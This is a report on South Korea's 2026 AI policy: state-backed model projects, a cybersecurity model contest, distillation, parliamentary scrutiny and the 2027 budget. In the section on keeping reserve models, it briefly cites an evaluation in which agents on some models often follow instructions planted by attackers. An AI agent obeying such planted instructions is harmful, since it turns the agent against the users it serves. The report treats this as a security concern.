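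The state is to pay part of the cost of running the service nationwide from 2027. Nam's report gives no amount, and the terms may change. On 2 December, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) confirmed the launch date. The day before, ZDNet Korea had reported that President Lee Jae-myung opposed providing AI for All for free and had proposed a "data dividend".

Naver, one of the country's best-known internet companies, didn't apply, saying it preferred to concentrate on its existing AI business. Nam reported that the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models had also deterred it. Naver already offers free AI services on its own platforms, so it will be competing with a state-supported service.

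### The cybersecurity model

On 3 September, Naver won the contest to build a cybersecurity model with a group of 32 companies and institutions. The ministry wanted Korean companies and agencies to have a model, trained on specialist security data, that could help them find software weaknesses and respond to attacks. The Naver group beat one led by SK Telecom, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

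Both sides had Korean general models to build on. Before LG teamed up with Naver, 최 (2026), in *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?*, described LG's plan to fine-tune EXAONE on security data. 서 (2026), in *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손…보안 9개사 참여*, reported that SK Telecom and Upstage planned to start from A.X K and Solar Open, the models they had developed in the foundation model project. The second track is meant to work this way, with specialized models built on general ones. But the SK Telecom and Upstage group, which planned to use models from two of the remaining teams, lost to a group led by a company that the ministry had eliminated in January.

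The state is lending Naver's group 256 B200s for up to ten months, which would cost about 17 billion won at Choi's rate. *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (장, 2026) reported that Naver was committing 4,000 of its own GPUs, worth about 200 billion won. The state's main contribution may therefore be bringing the group together and giving it access to data and customers.

ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry would review the work after five months before agreeing to the remaining five months. The group includes security companies with data on real attacks and organizations that would use the model, such as Korea Aerospace Industries and the nuclear power company Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power. Involving these potential users from the start should make the model more useful, though none has committed to buying it.

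A member of the group, Jiranjigyo Security, said the aim was to match Claude Mythos and OpenAI's specialized security models. That is very ambitious for a ten-month project, given how far behind Korean general models were in August. Lee Yong-joon, who teaches hacking and security at Far East University, regretted the late start and worried that foreign companies would widen their lead in the meantime. He thought the project had a better chance with problems particular to South Korea, such as attacks by North Korean groups and the theft of secrets from chipmakers. Foreign developers have less data on these problems, so a Korean model that is weaker overall might still handle them better.

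The timing is also later than Bae's first announcement suggested. Lee (2026) reported that announcement in July under the headline *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, but ten months from September 2026 ends in the summer of 2027.

### Who will buy Korean AI

The day after parliament passed the 2027 budget, industry and academic experts told Kim that money for development wouldn't be enough without customers. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wanted the state to be the first customer of Korean AI companies, because many startups have good technology but no record of supplying anyone, and other customers are reluctant to go first. A contract with a public body would give these startups that record.

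Ko also warned the government against developing its own public chatbots, because they could take business from private companies. AI for All partly avoids this problem, since private companies build and run it. But a free national chatbot still makes it harder for a startup to charge for a similar one, and the three large companies running the service already have customers. The benefit to smaller firms depends on how much the groups pay them for their models.

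Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the AI company 42Maru, also asked the government to create early demand. He wanted it to judge the budget by how many companies grew because of AI and how much economic value they produced, rather than by the amount spent. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korea IT Service Industry Association said that smaller businesses needed help to use existing AI services because building their own systems cost too much. He suggested connecting this help with existing support for factory automation, which would give the second track a way to reach manufacturers.

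The state's commitments to customers are much vaguer than its plans for developers. It has promised to pay part of the cost of AI for All from 2027, and it runs Korean models on the civil servants' platform. Neither commits it to buying a set amount of Korean AI over several years.

Public bodies may be slow to buy Korean models even when they want them. At a parliamentary forum in August, Kim Woo-je of Seoul National University of Science and Technology spoke about how long public bodies take to adopt new technology. 최 (2026), in *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다*, put the time from planning to the start of the main project at four years. At that pace, a public body that began planning around a model from the February 2027 evaluation would start using it in 2031, after many newer models had come out. Faster purchasing, with contracts that let an agency replace the model as better ones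 appear, would probably help the second track more than another 1,000 GPUs.

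## The dispute over whether the two tracks can stay distinct

Even if public bodies learn to buy AI faster, they may not choose the second track's models. Lee Seong-yeob, who teaches technology management at Korea University, argues that a successful Korean frontier model would take the customers those models are meant for. His argument is much stronger for the large general models that the finalists are building than for small models made for a particular job. Other critics worry that the state will pay twice for the same data, chips and engineering. That risk applies mostly to engineering, because the two projects could share data if the contracts allowed it.

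Officials have described the difference between the projects in two ways. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon says one project pushes past technical limits and the other gets AI into use. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters on 2 October 2026, according to 안's transcript, that both projects had the same goal of an independent Korean model but differed in the level they aimed for and in how the state provided resources. If Ryu is right, the state is paying for a better and a worse version of the same thing, and few users are likely to want the worse one.

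The performance targets don't separate the projects either, since the older project's 95 percent target may be at least as hard to meet as Ryu's aim for the frontier project, which is to come close to China's best models. The Electronic Times reported a somewhat higher goal for the frontier project, to surpass the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told the Korea Times that the government should first define what the frontier model is for and how long development will take, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The timetable matters because the finalists could reach the chosen level before customers can use the new model.

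### The displacement argument

Lee Seong-yeob said that once a frontier-level model exists, "domestic companies or public institutions are likely to use the frontier model". He wondered whether the state needed to continue the older project just to comply with its own policy. He suggested that concentrating resources on frontier AI could be more effective, since the leading models kept moving away from the project's original goal.

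In August he had found the programs easier to tell apart. His column *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (이, 2026) sorted them by purpose: independence for the foundation model project, world-class performance for frontier AI and universal access for AI for All. But he already warned that a parallel project could duplicate the foundation model project's goals and support, because that project was also supposed to produce a world-class model. He wanted the ministry to first consider turning the existing project into a frontier project, as one continuous effort. He also questioned whether cutting three teams to two was still the best method.

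His two positions are consistent. If the ministry had developed the existing project into a frontier project, there would have been no older model to displace. By October it had chosen to run the two projects separately, which raised the question of what the older one was still for.

His prediction has a good precedent. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers used only carefully designed prompts to get GPT-4, a general model, to score 90.2 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine, had scored 86.5 percent earlier that year. A company that spends a year adapting a model to its field can find that the next general model is better without adaptation.

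Many Korean workplaces already use Chinese open-weight models, so customers are behaving as Lee predicts, but with foreign models. If the frontier developer only matches those models, it will have to win the same customers from them, and the finalists may have few left to lose.

State rules could slow the displacement. According to Lee's August column, AI for All requires at least 50 percent Korean models that meet the foundation model project's standard of independence. 박 reported an 80 percent minimum for Korean models. Both figures could be right if the other 30 points can come from Korean models that don't meet the stricter standard. Either way, the rule protects Korean models from foreign ones but would not help the finalists compete with a Korean frontier model. They would benefit more from another rule in the column, which requires a company with its own model to take at least 30 percent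 of its models from other Korean companies.

### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries and answer doctors' questions about patient records. It could use a Korean frontier model or a small model that a developer has trained further on medical text. The table compares a hypothetical frontier model with a small model that has 27 billion parameters. In both cases, the hospital runs its own copy, stores each parameter in 8 bits and pays about 80 million won a year per B200, the price the ministry used for the third round.

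| | Frontier model | Small medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 27 billion |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 27 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 1,000 gigabytes | 27 gigabytes |
| B200 GPUs | 8 (one server) | 1 |
| Yearly lease | 640 million won | 80 million won |
| Operations per token | 100 billion | 54 billion |

Running its own copy of the frontier model would cost the hospital eight times as much, and one hospital would probably not send enough questions to keep eight GPUs busy. If hundreds of hospitals shared an installation, the chips would be busy all day, and computing per token would matter more than memory. The frontier model needs only about twice as much computing as the small one, because most of its parameters are inactive at any moment. Upstage's Solar Open 2, with 15 billion active parameters, would need less than either.

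The small model's price advantage depends largely on whether a hospital's records can leave its premises. A hospital that has to keep them on its own machines saves a great deal with the small model, while one that can send them to a shared service in South Korea saves much less. If the frontier developer doesn't publish its weights, a hospital that has to keep its records on-site may not be able to use the frontier model at all. Officials don't seem to have said whether the developer must publish them.

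**Latency.** Small models don't always answer faster. To produce each token, the small model's single chip has to read 27 gigabytes of active weights from memory, while each of the frontier model's eight chips reads about 6. With a single user, the frontier model could in theory be quicker, although its chips lose time exchanging results. The small model has a clearer advantage on a factory line, where it can run on a machine beside the equipment and keep working when the network fails.

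Google's MedGemma, released in 2025, is an existing model of this size. Google reported that its 27-billion-parameter text version scored 87.7 percent on MedQA, up from about 75 percent for the general model it was built on. That was within three points of DeepSeek-R1, at roughly a tenth of the running cost. Part of the saving probably comes from R1 generating long reasoning before it answers, which the table doesn't capture.

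An English exam is weak evidence of how a model would perform on Korean discharge summaries, and Google was testing its own model. Still, the result shows that further training can bring a small model close to a much larger one on a narrow task. It doesn't show that the small model could handle a rare disease or a long, multi-step task, where the frontier model's wider knowledge should help more.

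The hospital can also use both models. Lee Seung-hyun, the Gachon University adjunct professor who made proposals for the third round, wrote in a September column that many tasks don't need the best and most expensive model, and that the current trend is to match each task to a suitable one. At Google's ten-to-one price ratio, a hospital that sent 90 percent of its questions to the small model and the rest to the frontier model would pay 19 percent of what it would pay to send them all to the frontier model.

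Lee Seong-yeob is therefore right about large general models. A hospital that needs one will choose the best it can afford and is allowed to use, and the finalists' second-round models, at 250 billion parameters or more, compete in that market. The small medical model would still be useful. But a developer could build it on Google's Gemma instead of a Korean model, so demand for small models doesn't by itself justify paying two finalists to train large ones.

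### Distillation

The frontier project could also help produce the small models through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher answers many questions, the developer discards the bad answers, and the student learns to imitate the rest. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also use the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information than the chosen text.

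DeepSeek published a good test of this in January 2025. It fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with a version of R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning without a teacher model, the score was only 47 percent.

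If a Korean frontier model worked well as a teacher model for the hospital and factory models, each improvement in it could improve them too. The second track would then benefit from the frontier project's success, which is the best answer to the displacement argument.

Distillation supports spending on specialized models, but it weakens the case for having the foundation model project's two finalists train their own large general models, because one good teacher model can serve any number of student models. The finalists' experience would still be useful, since someone has to choose the tasks, check the answers and train the student models. But for most customers, that work needs far fewer than 1,000 GPUs.

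Korean developers don't have to wait for a Korean model to generate their training text. SK Telecom already used stronger open-source models to generate some of the training text for A.X K2. A Korean model about as good as China's best would not generate much better text for training in mathematics or coding than the Chinese models do. It might generate better text on Korean law, medicine and office work if its developer spends its data budget on those fields.

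A Korean teacher model would also be more dependable, because its state-backed developer could permit distillation. According to Lee Seung-hyun, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in September for distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies advised secretly giving suspicious accounts answers from a weaker model. A Korean company that built a training set from an American service could therefore, in principle, get worse data without knowing it.

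The frontier project may not want to let the second track distill its model, which means training other models on its outputs. AI companies commonly forbid customers to use their outputs to train competing models, and the project's private investors would have good reason to want the same rule. If the ministry expects the second track to draw on the frontier model, it should require permission to distill it before investors agree on a price for their shares.

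### A reserve for when foreign models stop

Lee Seung-hyun argues for keeping both projects mainly for security reasons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later both stopped working worldwide. By his account, the American commerce department had ordered the company to block all foreigners' access on national security grounds. Access took 19 days to restore, and government offices or essential industries that depended on those models could have stopped for that long.

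Chinese open-weight models can't be switched off this way, but he worried about what they might contain. He cited a 2025 evaluation by an American government testing center, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. He therefore wanted Korean models as a backup in government, finance, defense and major industries. He also wanted public contracts to let agencies switch models.

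A backup has to be installed before an emergency, and it sits idle most of the time. By the table's figures, a hospital would pay 640 million won a year to keep a frontier model in reserve and 80 million for a small one. The small model wouldn't do everything the hospital's usual model did, but Lee only asks that core systems keep some of their functions. The second track would therefore still have a purpose if the frontier model succeeded.

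Having more than one Korean supplier also makes sense. The state plans to concentrate its frontier money on a single developer, which could miss its target, go bankrupt or have a serious security failure. A finalist outside the frontier group could then keep a Korean model available.

His economic argument doesn't help to choose between the tracks. He estimates that the model's owner takes 70% of the value of every token, leaving 30% for chips, electricity and data centers. South Korea would therefore keep more of the money if Korean models produced the tokens. This applies to any Korean model, so the argument favors whichever one customers will use. Lee himself said that the government hadn't sufficiently explained how it would divide the roles.

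### What the tracks can share

The duplication argument reached parliament on 6 October. Han Jun-ho, a Democratic Party lawmaker, wanted the ministry to reuse the foundation model project's technology and people but asked it not to supply GPUs and money twice for the same development work, according to *한준호 의원 "독파모·프론티어 AI, GPU·예산 중복 투입 막아야"* (한, 2026). Choi Kyoung-jin recommended that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for datasets and other resources.

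The argument is much stronger for some inputs than for others.

| Input | Can both projects use it at the same time? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Licenses and ownership |
| Test sets | Yes | Keeping the questions secret |
| Trained weights | Yes | They save little computing |
| Engineers | No | A person can do only one full-time job |
| GPUs | No | Each hour goes to one user |

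Upgrading an existing model may save a frontier developer little training time. SK Telecom spent 70 days on A.X K2's main training run, for example, but on the low estimate of the new cluster's performance, 10,000 Vera Rubins could repeat it in about 22 hours. Starting from A.X K2's weights would also tie the developer to a design that SK Telecom chose for 512 GPUs. The records of which experiments failed are probably more useful than the weights.

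For the finalists, though, Choi's advice is better. They will have about a tenth of the frontier developer's GPUs, so they can gain more by adapting their existing models than by starting again with larger ones. Upgrades would also suit hospitals and factories, which don't want to replace a working system every six months.

Even if the frontier developer bought all the same data again, the waste would be small. Based on the figures in Lee Seong-yeob's column, the state's data support for two finalists comes to at most 20 billion won, or 2.5 percent of the 800 billion won planned for frontier data.

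The second track would suffer the larger loss if the finalists couldn't use the 800 billion won dataset, the best collection of training material the state has ever paid for. Copying the files costs almost nothing, but the ministry plans to pay through equity, and anything a company buys with its shareholders' money normally belongs to the company. To share the data as it did in the foundation model project, the ministry would have to buy it directly or require in the investment contract that other Korean developers can use it. The data suppliers would also have to agree, and they may charge more for a license that covers several companies.

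Engineers are the hardest resource for the two tracks to share. The ministry says talent will pass from the old project to the new one, but the people who know how to keep a very large training run stable already work for the finalists or for companies that have left the competition. If they move to an outside winner, the frontier project gains them at the second track's expense. If a finalist joins the frontier group and keeps its industry work, it must again divide the same people between the two. Temporary transfers would help if the engineers brought back what they had learned.

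Han's worry about GPUs is most serious if one company wins a place in both tracks. A finalist that joined the frontier project could in principle use 10,000 Vera Rubins while keeping about 1,000 B200s from the fourth round of the foundation model project. The company might use the B200s for industry models, as intended, but outsiders would find that difficult to check. The ministry could require any finalist that joins the frontier project to give up its fourth-round GPUs, then offer them to smaller companies or hospitals. That would fit Bae's September post, in which, iNews24 reported, he wanted to focus less on who should be eliminated and more on how to develop more possibilities.

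### Proposals to link the projects

The unnamed industry official who spoke to Nam wanted the projects linked "by any means" because companies had already put significant resources into the competition and produced results. The official has a point about fairness as well as efficiency, since a year spent training a large model for the state's competition should count for something in the next one.

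Lee Seong-yeob's idea of one continuous project would have linked the two tracks most closely, but it would have drawn the same complaint of favoritism that led the ministry to open a new competition. The participating companies' views are known mostly through Ryu, who, according to Nam, said they had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require something like the new project. This is weak support for two separate projects, because the ministry may still have meant to give the frontier work to the finalists when it consulted the companies, and any of the teams could have hoped to be a finalist.

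Bae replied to Han Jun-ho that the foundation model project's capabilities would lead into frontier development, but that this didn't make them one project. In its written statement of 2 October, the ministry likewise promised to link the two so that technology, talent and the wider ecosystem could support the frontier project.

By mid-October the ministry had published no mechanism for any of this. 이 found that it was still unclear how the projects would connect. The only concrete plan was to use the third-stage results in choosing the frontier developer. Choi Dong-won, the AI infrastructure official, said the ministry was still working out how the two projects should relate.

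Using the results would help the ministry judge who is capable, but it wouldn't move any data, code or engineers between the projects. If an outside company won, it could start with only what the foundation model project's teams had published. The ministry's promise also mainly covers what passes from the foundation model project to the frontier project. The opposite direction matters more for hospitals and factories, which would gain from the frontier project's data and from permission to distill its model.

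The application rules planned for December are the best place to settle this. Applicants could then factor in the cost of sharing when they seek private money. If the ministry waits until it has chosen a developer, it will have to ask the new shareholders to give up something they thought they had bought.

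## Parliament's scrutiny and the budget of December 2026

The ministry could wait until it invited applications to set the rules for linking the two projects, but it needed parliament's approval to spend anything on the frontier project. On 2 December 2026 parliament passed a budget that kept all or nearly all of the planned equity. In October an opposition lawmaker had pressed science minister Bae Kyung-hoon over who had decided on the project and why so little of the decision was documented. By November the argument had moved to the fund that would pay for the project.

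### The October hearings

Parliamentary committees question every ministry in an audit each autumn. On 6 October Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party asked who had decided to put 4.6 trillion won of state money into equity, and where and how they had made that decision. He demanded the meeting papers and asked whether Bae and a few colleagues had settled the matter among themselves.

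Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the presidential office, 서 reported. He said the project was still at the "ideation" stage and that some minutes weren't in order yet. When Park asked again for the papers, Bae said he would first have to consult the other ministries and the presidential office.

The remark about ideas was a weak excuse, because five weeks earlier the cabinet had approved a budget proposal with 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of a named type. The ministry had already decided how much to ask for and what to buy, though it was still working out who would receive the money.

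Park returned to the subject at the closing audit on 23 October. He complained that a 4 trillion won budget was based on a three-page document, according to *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"* (송, 2026). He asked whether the project was an "AI Daejang-dong", meant to create jobs for the government's allies and another hidden pool of money. Daejang-dong is a district of Seongnam where a few private investors made enormous profits from a property development. President Lee Jae-myung was the city's mayor at the time and denies wrongdoing.

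Sparse documentation is a good reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence of corruption, and the ministry has not yet chosen or paid a developer. Park's more practical concerns were about a monopoly and pressure on companies to invest. Bae seems to have addressed only the monopoly concern, by pointing to the open competition and the use of equity.

Bae told Park that the project was not a presidential order and that he hadn't heard the president's reaction directly. This is consistent with his earlier answer, since a minister can discuss a plan with the president's staff without an order from the president. The cabinet, which the president chairs, formally approved the proposal on 1 September. It is still unclear how the ministry had arrived at the amount and the method before then.

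Asked about the documents, Bae said that officials had taken minutes at some meetings but not others, and that the ministry had handed over everything it had officially recorded. Park also wanted the draft budget that the ministry had sent to the finance authorities on 29 May. Bae replied that those authorities objected because they had never given parliament such a draft before. He wouldn't override them but said Park's office could inspect the draft.

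The draft is probably more useful than the minutes because it should show the original amount and whether the ministry first asked for a grant for the two finalists of the foundation model project, as Bae says. The amount matters because Bae spoke of at least 3.5 trillion won in July, while the September proposal had 4.7 trillion. An inspection would let Park's staff check both points, but companies thinking of applying would still have to rely on the ministry's account.

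이 (2026) reported in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"* that the questioning lasted through the morning and afternoon. Bae called frontier AI a national strategic asset that the country had to secure. He said that failure could seriously affect the whole economy, and promised to consult parliament on how best to proceed. If failure could do that much harm, a written record of why the ministry chose this plan is all the more important.

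At the 6 October hearing, Lee Ju-hee of the ruling Democratic Party asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator on AI. 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) put the 2027 budget for AI performance and infrastructure at more than 6 trillion won, over 200 times the 27.4 billion for safety and trust, of which 15.2 billion was for safety technology. The ministry promised to announce safety measures in December.

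### The fight over the Future Response Fund

The Future Response Fund exists because a boom in computer chips has brought the state much more tax revenue than usual. The government wanted to put revenue above the long-term trend into the fund, spend some of it on selected programs and save the rest. The fund's growth account is to supply the frontier equity. The fund also has a general account and accounts for young people, the regions, and education and talent.

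Lawmakers from both parties were uneasy about the fund before they saw the full budget. At a budget committee session on 24 August, the People Power Party warned that it could become the government's pocket money, or a permanent supplementary budget that bypassed parliament. Democratic Party members supported the fund's purpose but wanted parliament to keep its right to examine the spending (박, 2026, *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 "국회 통제 필요"*).

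By mid-November the dispute had stalled several committees that examine individual ministries' budgets, and they were passing their hardest questions to the budget committee. On 22 November, 박 (2026) reported in *예산안 처리 시한 열흘 앞…與 '820조 원안 사수' 野 '미래대응기금 전액 삭감'* that the People Power Party wanted to delete the whole fund, while the Democratic Party defended the government's proposal.

The budget adjustment subcommittee put off its review of the fund until 26 November, six days before the legal deadline. That day Na Kyung-won of the People Power Party said a country earning this much should pay off debt instead of creating more. She wanted to scrap the fund and move all its money to the general budget, 박 reported.

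Her plan might not have ended the frontier project, since the state can also buy shares from its general budget. But the project would have lost its planned source of equity a week before the vote, and the government would have had to weigh the 4.7 trillion won against all its other spending. The opposition's objections to the fund were therefore a bigger threat to the project than the October hearings.

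The two parties' floor leaders negotiated all day on 1 December and reached a deal the next morning. According to *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나* (조, 2026), the opposition's main objections to the fund were the government's freedom to change the spending, the loss of tax transfers to local government and the failure to repay debt first. The opposition accepted the fund in return for tighter limits and a legal basis for using spare money to pay off government bonds.

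Parliament passed the budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). Total spending came to 825 trillion won, 4.1 trillion more than the government had proposed. Parliament hadn't raised the total above the government's figure in five years.

| Future Response Fund, 2027 | September proposal | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 162.3 trillion won | 201.5 trillion won |
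| Spending programs | 45.4 trillion won | 39.0 trillion won |
| Money kept in reserve | 104.4 trillion won | 129.2 trillion won |
| Change allowed in a main spending item without a vote | 30% | 20% |

The fund grew while its spending fell because the government added surplus revenue from 2026. Most of the 6.4 trillion won reduction in spending was not a saving. 임 (2026) reported in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* that 11 programs worth 6.9 trillion won had moved to the general budget and other funds. These programs include allowances for children, grants for marriage and childbirth, rental housing for young people and the relocation of public bodies to the regions.

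Parliament also added five programs, including 1 trillion won to repair old schools, according to 박 (2026), *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*. Subtracting 6.9 trillion won from 45.4 trillion and adding the school repairs gives 39.5 trillion, about half a trillion more than the final figure. Some of the fund's remaining programs must therefore have lost at least that much in total.

### Whether parliament cut the frontier money

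The frontier project doesn't seem to have been among those parliament cut. Parliament raised the ministry's whole budget by 81.5 billion won, to 29.73 trillion. The ministry's AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion, as 김 noted the day after the vote, and 4.6 trillion of that is for the GPUs, data and talent needed to build a top-level model. The ministry's published summary has no separate line for the equity, so what happened to it has to be inferred from these totals.

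The 4.6 trillion is probably September's 4.675 trillion with the later digits dropped, as Park was already using the lower figure in October.

A small cut is still possible. The ministry appears to have rounded other amounts in its December summary to the nearest 100 billion won. For example, its three large projects had 795.6 billion won in the proposal and 800 billion in the summary. If it rounded the frontier money the same way, the final amount is between 4.55 trillion and 4.65 trillion won, which is 25 billion to 125 billion less than proposed. The largest possible cut, 2.7 percent, would pay for about 325 of the 10,000 GPUs at the budgeted price of 385 million won each.

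The equity is also very unlikely to have been among the programs moved out of the fund. At 4.7 trillion won, it would have made up more than two thirds of the 6.9 trillion that moved, and news reports would probably have led with it rather than with marriage grants. According to 박 of ZDNet Korea, the ministry is still due to get 8.3 trillion won from the fund for growth industries and for training scientists and AI specialists. If that sum includes the frontier equity, the equity accounts for more than half of the ministry's share and about a third of the 13.7 trillion won in the growth account.

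### The conditions on the money

Parliament doesn't appear to have attached any conditions to the frontier project itself. Korean lawmakers often add written requests to budgets, but news reports on the final budget mention none about the choice of developer, the private contribution or the documents Park wanted.

The general limit on the fund does apply, so the government can raise or lower a main spending item by up to 20 percent without asking parliament. If the frontier equity is its own main item, the government can change it by about 935 billion won. Under the original 30 percent rule, it would have been 1.4 trillion. If the equity is part of a larger item, the government can change it by more, because the 20 percent applies to the whole item.

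Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, told Park that 20 percent was still a lot of money, and objected that the fund amounted to borrowing to invest in shares and putting taxes into risky assets. He was criticizing the whole fund, but his objection applies well to the frontier project, because the state will buy shares in a single developer that may never make a profit.

Other economists would have preferred to repay debt. Hwang Seong-hyun of Incheon National University said the basic problem was that the state was adding to its debt while setting aside a large reserve. This argument has some merit against a reserve of 129 trillion won, but much less against the frontier project. The equity equals about 0.3 percent of the state's planned debt of 1,510 trillion won, so the case for or against the project depends on what the model would be worth.

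Hwang's criticism may matter more if the developer needs a second investment. 임 reported that the National Assembly Budget Office, which advises parliament, expects tax revenue to exceed its long-term trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. By then the first Vera Rubin chips will be two or three years old, and a developer still trying to keep up with China's best models would want newer ones. The reserve could cover more than three years of spending at the 2027 rate, so there would probably be enough money. But it would no longer come from a surplus, and the frontier project would have to compete for it with programs that also need money every year.

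Lawmakers could have set stricter terms, such as requiring the ministry to publish the selection criteria before paying anything or to secure other Korean developers' access to the 800 billion won dataset. But the budget subcommittee had less than a week for the entire fund, and it spent that time debating whether the fund should exist.

### What the second track gets

Parliament left the AI budget total unchanged, so the September breakdown, whose four parts 서 reported, is the best available guide to how the ministry will divide the money.

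| Part of the ministry's AI budget | Proposed for 2027 (billion won) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level models and technology | 5,593.7 | 59% |
| AI services and use | 1,861.1 | 20% |
| Wider access, universities and international cooperation | 1,170.7 | 12% |
| Data centers, physical AI and chips | 795.6 | 8% |

Services and use therefore get about a third as much as models and technology. The ministry's proposal for services and use includes 250 billion won for AI for All. Gong Jin-ho, an official in charge of AI policy planning, said this would include renting about 2,000 B200 GPUs, enough for 10 million users a day. That is about four times as many GPUs as the ministry is lending the service's three groups in 2026.

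At the third-round lease rate, leasing those GPUs would cost about 160 billion won, leaving 90 billion for the rest of the service. The published figures don't include a separate amount for the foundation model project's fourth round of support, so the budget doesn't show how many GPUs the finalists will get.

### The call for applicants

The ministry had withheld the details mainly because parliament hadn't settled the budget, and the vote removed that reason. But as of 5 December, the call for applicants doesn't appear to have opened, and reports on the ministry's final budget on 3 December didn't mention one.

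The three-day delay is minor, but the ministry also doesn't seem to have published the application criteria that Nam had expected in October. Companies still don't know what form the investment will take, how much private money they must bring, or what advantage the finalists will have.

The remaining steps overlap.

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Call for applicants | December 2026 |
| Foundation model teams finish their third-round work | End of January 2027 |
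| Ministry names the two finalists | Mid-February 2027 |
| Korea Development Bank reviews the investment | No date announced |
| Ministry selects the frontier developer | February 2027 at the earliest |
| Frontier project starts | March 2027 |

In the first foundation model competition, held in 2025, the ministry took 45 days from the call to the choice of five teams. If it opened the frontier call on 15 December and worked at the same speed, it would have a preferred developer on 29 January. That would leave a month for the bank's review before the end of February.

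The comparison makes the new timetable look easier to meet than it is, because the 2025 teams didn't need to raise trillions of won from investors or agree on ownership. A choice in January would also come before the third-stage results, which 이 says the ministry wants to use. The ministry could speed this up by choosing a preferred applicant in February and making the investment conditional on the bank's approval and the private money. Even then, March is a more realistic start for detailed negotiations than for training on new chips.

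### Who might apply

No company appears to have announced a bid yet, which is unsurprising because the terms have not been published. The groups that formed for the cybersecurity contest in September are the best clue to which companies might work together. SK Telecom and Upstage bid together, while LG's IT services company, LG CNS, joined Naver's winning group. Each pairing would combine a large company with people who have trained large models.

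A group led by SK Telecom would be a good candidate if the selectors give weight to the foundation model project, in which SK Telecom and Upstage took the top two places in August. A bid by LG and Naver would be better funded, although Naver needs the state's offer less after its Brookfield deal.

Motif is too small to lead a bid easily, but its experience with agent work would make it a valuable partner for either group. Kakao and KT are about to launch AI for All, so they would probably find it easier to join a group as an investor or a customer than to lead one.
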